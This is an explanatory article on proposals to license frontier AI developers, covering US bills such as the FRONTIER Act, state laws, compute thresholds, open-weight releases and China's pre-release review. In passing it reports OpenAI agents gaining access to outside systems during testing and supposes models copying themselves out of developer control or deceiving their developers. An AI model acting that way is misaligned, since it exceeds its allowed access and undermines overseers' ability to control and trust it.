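# Licensing frontier AI developers, mandatory minimum rules, and the choice of regulator

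## What a license is, and how the idea reached frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can afford the computing power to train them. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and sometimes the companies themselves have proposed that frontier developers should need a government license, much as banks, airlines and makers of new drugs do. A license in this sense is permission from a public authority to do something that is illegal without it. The authority can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or later withdraw it. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor any American state requires a license to train or release an AI model, although three states have placed lighter duties on companies that do.

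The AI industry also uses "license" to mean a software license, which is permission from the owner of a work rather than from a government official. Developers usually attach one when they release an open model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone may download, and it may forbid particular uses.

### One model release under five kinds of rule

Suppose a company, Larkfield, has finished training a model and plans to sell access to it from March 1. Larkfield's tests in January suggest that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. Its engineers believe their safeguards will stop customers from using this ability, but they may be wrong.

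Under a disclosure rule, Larkfield must publish documents such as its safety plan and a summary of the January tests. Officials can fine the company for lying or for publishing nothing. Disclosing alarming test results may also drive away customers or attract press attention. But if Larkfield publishes honestly and releases the model anyway, it has complied, and the rule gives the state no power to block the release.

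Registration is a duty to file information with an authority before acting. In February, Larkfield sends in a form with its name, the computing power it used, the planned date and a contact person. A clerk checks that the form is complete, but nobody at the agency judges whether the model is safe, so the agency can't reject a complete filing on that ground. The government learns that the model exists, which can be useful in an emergency. People confuse registration with licensing partly because a licensing agency would collect much the same paperwork.

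A certificate is a statement by a qualified body that a product or company meets a standard. Larkfield hires an outside assessor, who examines the model and decides whether to certify it. Where certification is voluntary, Larkfield can release the model without it but loses a selling point. If a statute forbade release without the certificate, the certificate would in effect be a license, and the assessor would have the power to refuse it.

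Under liability law, Larkfield faces no claim until someone is hurt. If attackers use its model in June to black out a city, the victims sue, and a court decides, perhaps years later, whether the company took reasonable care and what it owes. The prospect of that lawsuit gives Larkfield a reason to be careful in February. That reason is weaker if the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because a bankrupt defendant pays only part of what it owes. It is also weaker if victims cannot prove which model the attackers used.

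Under a license, Larkfield cannot legally release the model on March 1 unless the authority has approved it. Larkfield hands over the January results, and the authority may ask for more tests, approve release on condition that ordinary customers cannot reach the dangerous ability, or refuse. If the safeguards fail in June, it can suspend the license. Perhaps the plainest difference between a license and the other four is that Larkfield cannot sell the model if the authority does nothing, whereas it can under disclosure, registration, voluntary certification or liability. Supporters want a license because it shifts the burden of doubt from the public to the company. Opponents object to this shift because a slow or timid agency can hold back a useful and harmless model for months without having to defend a refusal.

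A license can apply to a company, as a bank charter does, or to each product, as with a new drug that the Food and Drug Administration must approve before sale. AI proposals have used "license" for both.

### Rules that the parties can change and rules that they cannot

Lawyers distinguish between default rules and mandatory rules. A default rule applies only if the people concerned have not arranged otherwise. For example, when someone dies without a will, state law sets the share of the property each relative receives, but anyone who dislikes those shares can write a will. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. A worker covered by a minimum wage law, for example, can still claim the full minimum after signing a contract for less.

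A license achieves little if the company can avoid its conditions by contract, for example by promising an investor a fixed release date whatever the tests show, or by paying an outside tester to skip the hard tests. The conditions therefore have to be mandatory rules, which bind Larkfield and its investors, contractors and customers whatever their contracts say.

### The proposals of 2023 and OpenAI's changes of position

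Licensing reached the American debate on frontier AI largely through the Senate. On May 16, 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also asked for independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted rules for particular risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and the two approaches are still debated.

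Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for the idea more fully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper had 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. Its case rests on three properties of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once many people have access to a model. Models can also spread quickly, which lets users get around the developer's safeguards.

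Together, these properties weigh against relying on penalties after harm. If nobody can recall a model that has already spread, fining its developer does not undo the release. But these properties alone do not show that a government agency would find a dangerous capability that the developer had missed, and if it would not, a license adds little safety.

Anderljung and colleagues called for a process to set safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and for some means of making developers comply. Licensing was one of several options they considered for compliance. Voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough without government involvement. A supervisory authority could identify and punish breaches, or the state could license the deployment of frontier models "and potentially the development". The caution about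 development is understandable, because an agency that licensed training would have to rely on forecasts, with no finished model to test. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. That is a serious gap for a licensing scheme in particular, because a company has to know whether it must apply.

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, the two senior members of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a short framework for an AI law. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework did not distinguish between registration and licensing. Companies would register with the body, and their licenses would depend on maintaining programs for risk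 management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Congress did not enact the framework.

OpenAI's support for licensing, by then well known, did not last. On May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. He still accepted some federal rules, provided they were light. The politics had changed too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing in 2023 with a later federal government that worried mainly about overregulation and actively opposed state laws on frontier models.

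On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules for the most advanced AI systems, after several incidents in which its own AI agents had gained access to outside systems during testing. It wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident-reporting rules, and urged Congress to act before adjourning in December. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments," according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, on independent assessment of AI systems, though it had earlier declined to support some of the four.

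A syndicated report, NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, describes this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. It does reverse Altman's 2025 testimony, but it is also a partial return to the company's 2023 position. OpenAI is again asking for mandatory rules, though the measures Reuters listed do not include the licensing agency. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests, which could bring them closer to the 2023 position. Such a gate is a license only if an authority must consent before the model is deployed. If the developer runs the required tests and then decides for itself, the gate is a mandatory testing rule, and Larkfield could still release on March 1.

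OpenAI also has its own interests here. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the request, and NDTV reports that critics close to the White House argue the leading companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI responds that the framework should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, base duties on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size, and not be used to restrict open models. That answers the complaint for today's small firms, but less fully for a newcomer that builds a model powerful enough to fall under the rules and then has to bear costs that established companies can spread over far larger revenues.

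### The law in December 2026

Three states have enacted laws aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three laws require developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them, and publish a safety framework that explains how they do both.

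The state laws differ in the details that CSIS compares. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53's deadline depends on the incident's severity. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and CSIS finds no such protection in RAISE. The largest difference is that Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they have used outside evaluators. Legislators in both of those states removed a stricter requirement from an earlier version of the bill.

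None of the three statutes creates a license. If the imaginary Larkfield published its framework, assessed its model and reported its incidents, it could release the model without approval from any official in California, New York or Illinois. The outside evaluator in Illinois would examine the company but could not veto the release on the state's behalf. A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would also have placed duties on suppliers of computing power, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. On that reading, the statutes mostly require what the largest developers had already promised or begun to do. That is still a real change, because a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes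 inconvenient.

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Federal officials restricted access to some models during 2026, using export-control powers rather than a law written for the purpose.

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill aims to establish federal oversight of catastrophic risk from the largest models. Large developers would publish and follow a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and register with a new official in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's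 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill applies the word "license" to the private organizations that would assess the very largest developers, but those developers would not need permission to release a model. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop in an emergency, and would have to justify the order if the developer contested it at a hearing. Under a license, the developer would have to justify the release beforehand.

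Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the bill's future now depends on a new Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November but warned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on November 29 that the full text was still unpublished. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January 2027 unless the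 outgoing Congress passes it first.

Other members want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, it would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. While it lasted, the pause would be stricter than a license, because no developer could apply for an exception, however good its evidence. What followed would depend on the powers Congress gave the agency.

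## Which developers and activities would need a license

A licensing statute must specify who needs a license before an agency can judge any application. Mistakes about coverage are also more serious under a licensing rule than under a disclosure rule. A company that wrongly thinks a disclosure law does not apply to it can publish the missing document late and pay a fine, but a company that makes the same mistake about a licensing law may have spent a year selling a product it had no right to sell.

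Legislators have two main ways to decide who needs a license. They can base the requirement on the model, so that it applies to anyone who builds a model with a certain property. That property is nearly always training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The other way is to base the requirement on the company's revenue or research spending.

### The trouble with counting operations

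SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. One advantage of a compute threshold for licensing is that developers can usually tell whether they need a license before paying for a large training run, because they plan such runs well in advance. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would not give them this notice, because those abilities appear during or after training.

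Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem before answering, and it did better the longer it worked. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. Part of a model's ability now comes from the computing power it uses while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

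Counting the operations used in training is also difficult. OpenAI's method relies on synthetic data, which other models generate, and legislators must decide whether to count the operations that produced it. They must also decide whether to count work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, which happens often. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, and a small model whose design a much larger one discovered. These questions can be answered, but states could answer them differently, and a developer would have reason to prefer the answer that kept it just under the threshold.

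If licensing depended on a model's dangerous abilities rather than on compute, developers would have a reason not to test for those abilities. The developer is usually the first to find out that a model can, for example, help build a weapon, and that discovery would bring the company under the licensing law. Regulators still depend on developers for most of what they know about these models, so the law should not discourage testing.

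### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover the few large companies at the frontier. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

The case for regulating developers rather than individual models is partly practical. The list of leading AI companies changes more slowly than the models do, and a legislator with no technical training can follow it. The other argument is that some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Risks can also arise from a combination of models. Suppose a developer has one model that is a capable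 autonomous agent but knows nothing about pathogens, and another that is weak in general but holds unpublished data on them. A regulator who looked at each model separately might approve both, although together they could be dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking more than drug manufacturing, because a developer keeps running, monitoring and changing its models after release. Once a manufacturer has shipped a batch of pills, little that happens at the company makes those pills more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's controls can make a safe account risky overnight. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right, a license for AI should look more like a bank charter than the approval of a single drug.

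They do not propose a license, however. They argue about who the rules should cover and leave open what the rules should require, which could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A reader can therefore agree with them about who should be covered and still reject licensing.

Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, as bank regulators do with firms under common control, and that such splitting would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leaders. They seem right about crude evasion. Ordinary accounting could cause more trouble, because a company that trains models and serves customers on the same chips has to decide how much of the cost of those chips counts as research.

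A harder objection is that companies that spend little may also come to build dangerous models. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders would miss the company that developed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer. They still think the leading companies would need special oversight, because the newest risks would appear there first. This is a fair reason to cover large companies, but it does not show that covering only them is enough.

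### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines both kinds of threshold. The July text of the bill, which Representative Trahan's office posted on her website, starts with compute and then sorts developers into tiers by money. The bill would not license developers, but Congress could use the same tiers to decide who needs a license.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
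|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No test | No test | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

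The totals include affiliates (companies under common control), which largely prevents a developer from lowering its totals by splitting into several companies. Developers recalculate the totals on the first day of each month. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of the required size, so it cannot wait until the run finishes to check whether the law applies.

The bill also counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, toward the total. The definition does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. It is also unclear how it applies to a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model. Because the total includes the original training run, a literal reading might make a firm with one rented server a frontier developer, which is very unlikely to be the bill's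 aim.

Registration is the closest the bill comes to a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people. Congress could turn this into a licensing rule by requiring approval instead of a filing, without changing the tiers.

Combining the tests still leaves one gap. A large developer's safety framework has to apply to each of its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a small but capable model like o1-mini could fall outside the framework even if a top-tier company built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated combined tests of this kind and called them a sensible intermediate step, but warned that they keep the drawbacks of a compute trigger.

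### What "and" does to a company with no revenue

A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to fall into either of the upper tiers. Suppose Larkfield raises $12 billion from investors, spends all of it on AI over three years, trains a model with 3 x 10^26 operations and sells nothing. Its spending exceeds the threshold for a very large developer by $2 billion, but it has no revenue, so it doesn't qualify even as a large developer. It doesn't need a safety framework, an audit or registration, and no verifier will examine it. If it keeps the model for its own use, it only has to report serious incidents, because the duty to publish a report begins with deployment to outsiders.

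Now suppose Larkfield starts selling access and takes in $51 million. It becomes a large developer and has at least 90 days to meet the additional duties. Once its revenue over 36 months passed $5 billion, it would also need a verifier, even if it were still selling access to the same model.

Revenue gives some indication of how many people use a company's products and whether it can afford an auditor, but little indication of whether its model could help an attacker or escape the developer's control. A company that sells nothing may even be less constrained, since it has no customers to notice when something goes wrong.

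Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) avoids this result because it would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Larkfield spends $4 billion a year on average, so it would be covered even if it had no customers. PPC Land reported that an earlier Anthropic proposal on transparency also required a developer to meet only one financial threshold, about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

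Anthropic's framework requires a company to meet only one of its spending and revenue thresholds, but it still misses some companies that the FRONTIER Act would cover. A company that spends $400 million a year and earns $100 million would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which counts totals over three years, but would fall below both of Anthropic's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act covers smaller companies that already have sales, while Anthropic's framework covers companies that have money but no sales. For a license aimed at catastrophic harm, missing a company with billions of dollars and no sales seems worse than missing a smaller one with sales.

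Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, would not have covered it either. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill applied to developers using more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

### How a fixed line drifts

Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability. If the improvement is threefold a year, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 x 10^25 after one year, 1.1 x 10^25 after two, and 3.7 x 10^24 after three. By then a developer could build the dangerous model with less than a twenty-fifth of the law's threshold for frontier work. Even under Anthropic's lower threshold of 10^25, the model would escape coverage after a little over two years.

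The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a twofold improvement each year, the ability would need 1.25 x 10^25 operations after three years, still above Anthropic's line. With a fivefold improvement, it would need only 8 x 10^23. Reasoning at the time of use makes any single rate even less certain. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who claimed in October 2024 that the reasoning approach was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. He was describing his own employer's method, and the method uses more compute each time someone runs the model, so his figure does not belong in the calculation above. But it suggests that training compute can greatly understate a model's ability.

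The FRONTIER Act is poorly suited to keeping up with this drift. It requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency," but allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. If the review found that 10^25 operations were now enough to produce a dangerous model, the Under Secretary could publish the finding, but Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold.

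One reason for a power that can only raise the threshold is that chips are getting cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are ordinary by then. Without a way to raise the threshold, the law would gradually cover much of the industry. This was the most common complaint about SB 1047, and its drafters responded by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. However, the law can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, because harmless models cross the threshold while dangerous ones stay below it.

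An agency that could also lower the threshold could respond to both problems, but companies might then become subject to the rule with little warning. Anthropic's framework calls for a yearly review and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually have to replace one based on training. That change would bring back the problem of developers who prefer not to test their models' capabilities, unless the law also required the tests.

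How much the drift matters depends on the purpose of the license. It matters little if the aim is to watch the newest and least understood models, since an old ability that has become cheap is no longer the concern. It matters more if the aim is to prevent a particular harm, such as an attack on a power grid, which is just as bad when a cheap model makes it possible. Sponsors of licensing usually have the second aim, and a compute threshold that can only rise serves it poorly.

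### Licensing the training, the use or the release

Suppose a developer called Larkfield starts training a model in June, its staff begin using the model in November, and customers get access in March. The law could require permission at any of these points.

Requiring a license before training would let the agency stop a dangerous model from being built, which would also prevent its theft. Early control matters because some of the behavior that worries researchers most, such as a model deceiving its developer, could arise during training. But the agency would have no model to test, as Anderljung and colleagues recognized when they hesitated over licensing development. It could still examine Larkfield's security, staff vetting and plan for stopping the run if something went wrong, so a license to train would probably be a license for the company in practice. Refusing a license would also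 stop research that might have turned out harmless, and the agency would never learn which refusals had been mistakes.

Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook. A developer may have its model write software, guard its networks or help train the next model long before any customer sees it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if the model has aims its developer didn't intend, the fault can pass into everything it builds or monitors. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and require the private verifiers to examine internal use too. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that Trahan's revised version would go further by adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

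Requiring developers to report internal use of a model is simpler than requiring a license for it. Internal use has no clear starting point, because engineers run unfinished versions of a model throughout its training. A strict ban on unlicensed use would also block the tests that a license application depends on. The statute would therefore need an exception for evaluation, and a company could describe much of its ordinary work as evaluation. A workable license might cover only specified uses, such as giving the model control over security systems or over the training of its successor.

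The release date is public, and by then there is a finished model to test. Release also increases the number of people who could misuse the model from a few hundred employees to perhaps millions of customers. But licensing at this stage gives up any protection that an earlier license would have given against theft, sabotage or a failure inside the company. It also delays useful products, which hurts the public as well as the developer.

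The agency would also have to decide what counts as a release. Developers change their models constantly, and a license for each small change would be unworkable. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report for a "substantial modification," such as a significant new feature that calls for a fresh risk assessment, and leaves the details to regulations. Anthropic's proposal would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in an area of serious risk, or when it is released with materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic's test looks better suited to a license because it depends on whether the risk has increased, so a change such as a redesigned menu would not require a new license.

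### Open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own computers and sells access. If the safeguards on Larkfield's hosted model fail, Larkfield can repair them or shut the model off the same day, and an agency can order it to. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and keep them. Larkfield can then delete its own copy, but not the thousands that may be on other people's computers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

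Suspension is therefore close to useless after an open release, so the agency must make its one real decision beforehand. This is perhaps the strongest argument for a license at any stage. It also means that approval of a hosted model should not automatically cover publication of its weights. The FRONTIER Act has a mild version of this rule, listing the release of weights among possible substantial modifications. A developer that had been selling access to a model would have to publish a new report if the change called for a fresh risk assessment.

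Refusing to license an open-weight model also means losing its benefits. Open weights let outside researchers examine the model directly and let small companies build on it without depending on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw access. These benefits are permanent once the weights are released. An agency that worried only about misuse would be tempted to refuse every strong open model, because it would be blamed for harm from a model it approved but not for research that a refusal prevented.

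A sensible agency would ask how much danger the release adds to what is already available. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk reflects this approach by leaving out information that people can already get in similar form elsewhere. But the exclusion does not count other foundation models as a source, so Larkfield could not use it merely by showing that a rival's open model gives the same answers. Larkfield might still be able to make that argument under another clause, which limits the weapons risk to assistance "that is not publicly available." Legislators would need to decide whether a licensing statute should count rival models. Counting them would make each open release easier to justify than the last, but excluding them may lead the agency to refuse a model that adds almost nothing to the danger.

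### Whether a license would shut out newcomers

Opponents of licensing often say that it would protect the leading companies. This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith. An application takes lawyers, security staff and outside testers, and much of that cost is the same for a company with one model as for a company with twenty. Established developers also know the officials, and their existing practices are likely to become the standard for everyone else. A newcomer has to persuade investors to pay for training a model that an agency might not let it sell. Some newcomers would never start, and the resulting loss of competition would not be visible.

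No American agency has licensed a frontier model, so there is no record of what compliance costs. If a license cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, the three-year total would be 3 percent of the $1 billion that a company must spend to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, and 0.3 percent of the $10 billion for a very large one. The smaller company's burden would be ten times heavier as a share of spending, but 3 percent is unlikely to stop a company that can raise $1 billion.

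Delay could do more damage than the paperwork. A company that spends $1 billion evenly over three years would spend roughly $167 million during a six-month wait for a decision, more than five times the cost of the paperwork, while its new model earned nothing. Some of that money would still pay for useful research. But an established company can cover its expenses with sales of older models while it waits, and a newcomer may have no such income. The objection is therefore much stronger against a slow agency than against an expensive application.

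Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, warned in December that compliance costs could fall hardest on smaller businesses, Keith reports. He was talking about state laws that differ from one another, so his warning applies only indirectly to licensing. A single federal license might reduce the cost he described.

Supporters reply that high thresholds would exempt small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They add that a high spending threshold would reduce the pressure toward concentration and let regulators reserve their scarce staff for the companies that matter.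 Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would never train a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

This reply works for a firm that intends to stay small, but less well for one that wants to overtake OpenAI and must cross every threshold as it grows. Just below a threshold, such a firm has a reason to slow its growth or sell itself to a company that already has a license. One advantage of tiers over a single threshold is that duties increase in smaller steps.

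The exemption can also work against the purpose of the license. The revenue test in the FRONTIER Act spares a company that is still building its first product, and it spares Larkfield, with its $12 billion, for the same reason. Anthropic's test handles this better because a company can qualify through either revenue or research spending. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research is not small, whatever its sales, and it can afford to apply. A company that spends and earns much less would not need a license until it grew.

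## What a developer would have to show before approval

A licensing law has to specify who must apply and what an applicant must show. What an applicant must show depends on how much judgment the authority exercises. A developer has to provide little if the authority only checks that a form is complete, but an authority that decides whether a model is safe enough to release needs evidence about the model and a way to judge the quality of that evidence.

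### Filing

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues for starting with a national registry, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. A developer would register its most advanced models before offering them in the country. For each model, it would disclose how much computing power and data it used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, which safety tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, but it would face penalties for lying or leaving things out. Hadfield reasons that officials cannot sensibly decide how to regulate frontier models while most of the knowledge about them stays inside private companies.

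Her registry could also halt commercial use of a model after its release. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work, and would face penalties if they didn't. If the registry suspended the registration of Larkfield, the imaginary developer, its customers would have to stop using the model. Officials could therefore exercise a good deal of judgment, but only after release. This goes beyond ordinary registration but is weaker than a license, because the authority has to find the danger while the model is already in use.

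Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act requires much less, because its disclosure statement identifies only the company, its owners and its contact people, and includes nothing about the model. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. It must renew the statement every year and pay a fee toward the cost of the registry. Operating without a current statement would cost $10,000 a day.

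The safety information goes into a separate report under section 4(d), which covers the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer must publish it "before, or concurrently with," release, so Larkfield could post the report and open sales on the same morning. An official who found the January test results alarming might not read them until customers already had access.

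### Compulsory testing

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had called for licenses, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Congress has not enacted it. The bill would require developers of models above a compute threshold to take part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and design details on request. Department staff would then attack the model with methods at least as strong as those they expect from real attackers, and send the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that released a model without complying, even as a free download, would pay at least $1 million a day.

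The bill makes release depend on taking part in the program but sets no result that the model must achieve, so Biometric Update overstates it by calling it pre-market approval. If the department confirmed that Larkfield's model could attack power stations, Larkfield could still release it, provided the company had cooperated. Similarly, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says the bill gives the department no formal oversight of developers, but it argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. That could matter a great deal, because the department would need expert testers, and developers would have little reason to fear tests that it lacked the staff to run.

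The program looks more like a trial run for licensing. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that draws on the test results and covers standards, certification and licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for nationalization in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. One advantage of testing first is that Congress would learn what the tests can detect before making release depend on passing them.

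### China's pass mark

China already requires some generative AI services to pass a government review before they are offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion. The company submits its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety assessment. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, examines the material and tests the service, and the national office then decides whether to accept the filing.

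Hadfield cites a 2024 draft of the Chinese standard as an example of the state telling developers exactly what to achieve. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The regulator counted 302 services that had completed the process by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes only the successes, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

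The Chinese system shows that a government can review hundreds of services before release without halting the industry. But the reviews mainly test content, such as political statements, discrimination and false information, which is comparatively easy to check because a reviewer can read an answer and mark it. A 90 percent pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000. That may be tolerable when each bad answer does a little harm, but not when a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon.

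### Full approval, step by step

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval system for frontier AI, modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. In this system, a new federal agency would have to consent once before training and again before release.

Larkfield would first report how much computing power it planned to use. If the plan exceeded the threshold, it would apply for permission to train. The application would describe the model's design, training data and intended customers, the training timetable, the safety measures, and the security of the data centers. It would also predict how well the model would perform at several checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. The agency would examine the reasoning behind these forecasts, because the security it demanded would depend on them. Larkfield would have reason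 to forecast honestly, because predicting too much ability would mean paying for protection it did not need, and predicting too little might lead the agency to stop the training run.

The agency would then compare each checkpoint with the forecast. If Larkfield's model matched the best existing models when training was only a third complete, the agency could order a pause until Larkfield had improved its security and revised its forecasts. During the same months, the agency and Larkfield would write two documents. The certification basis would list everything that had to be true of the model before release, and the certification plan would list the tests that would show it. Writing these during training saves time and makes it harder for a developer to choose its tests after seeing which ones the finished model passes.

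After training, Larkfield would run the tests and submit the results with its arguments. The agency would have full access to the model, including the weights. It would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling Larkfield which ones, and add its own. If the model failed a requirement, Larkfield could offer more evidence or retrain the model, though retraining would mean repeating many of the tests. It could also ask for a narrower approval, since a model too dangerous for the public might still be acceptable for a few power companies looking for flaws in their own systems.

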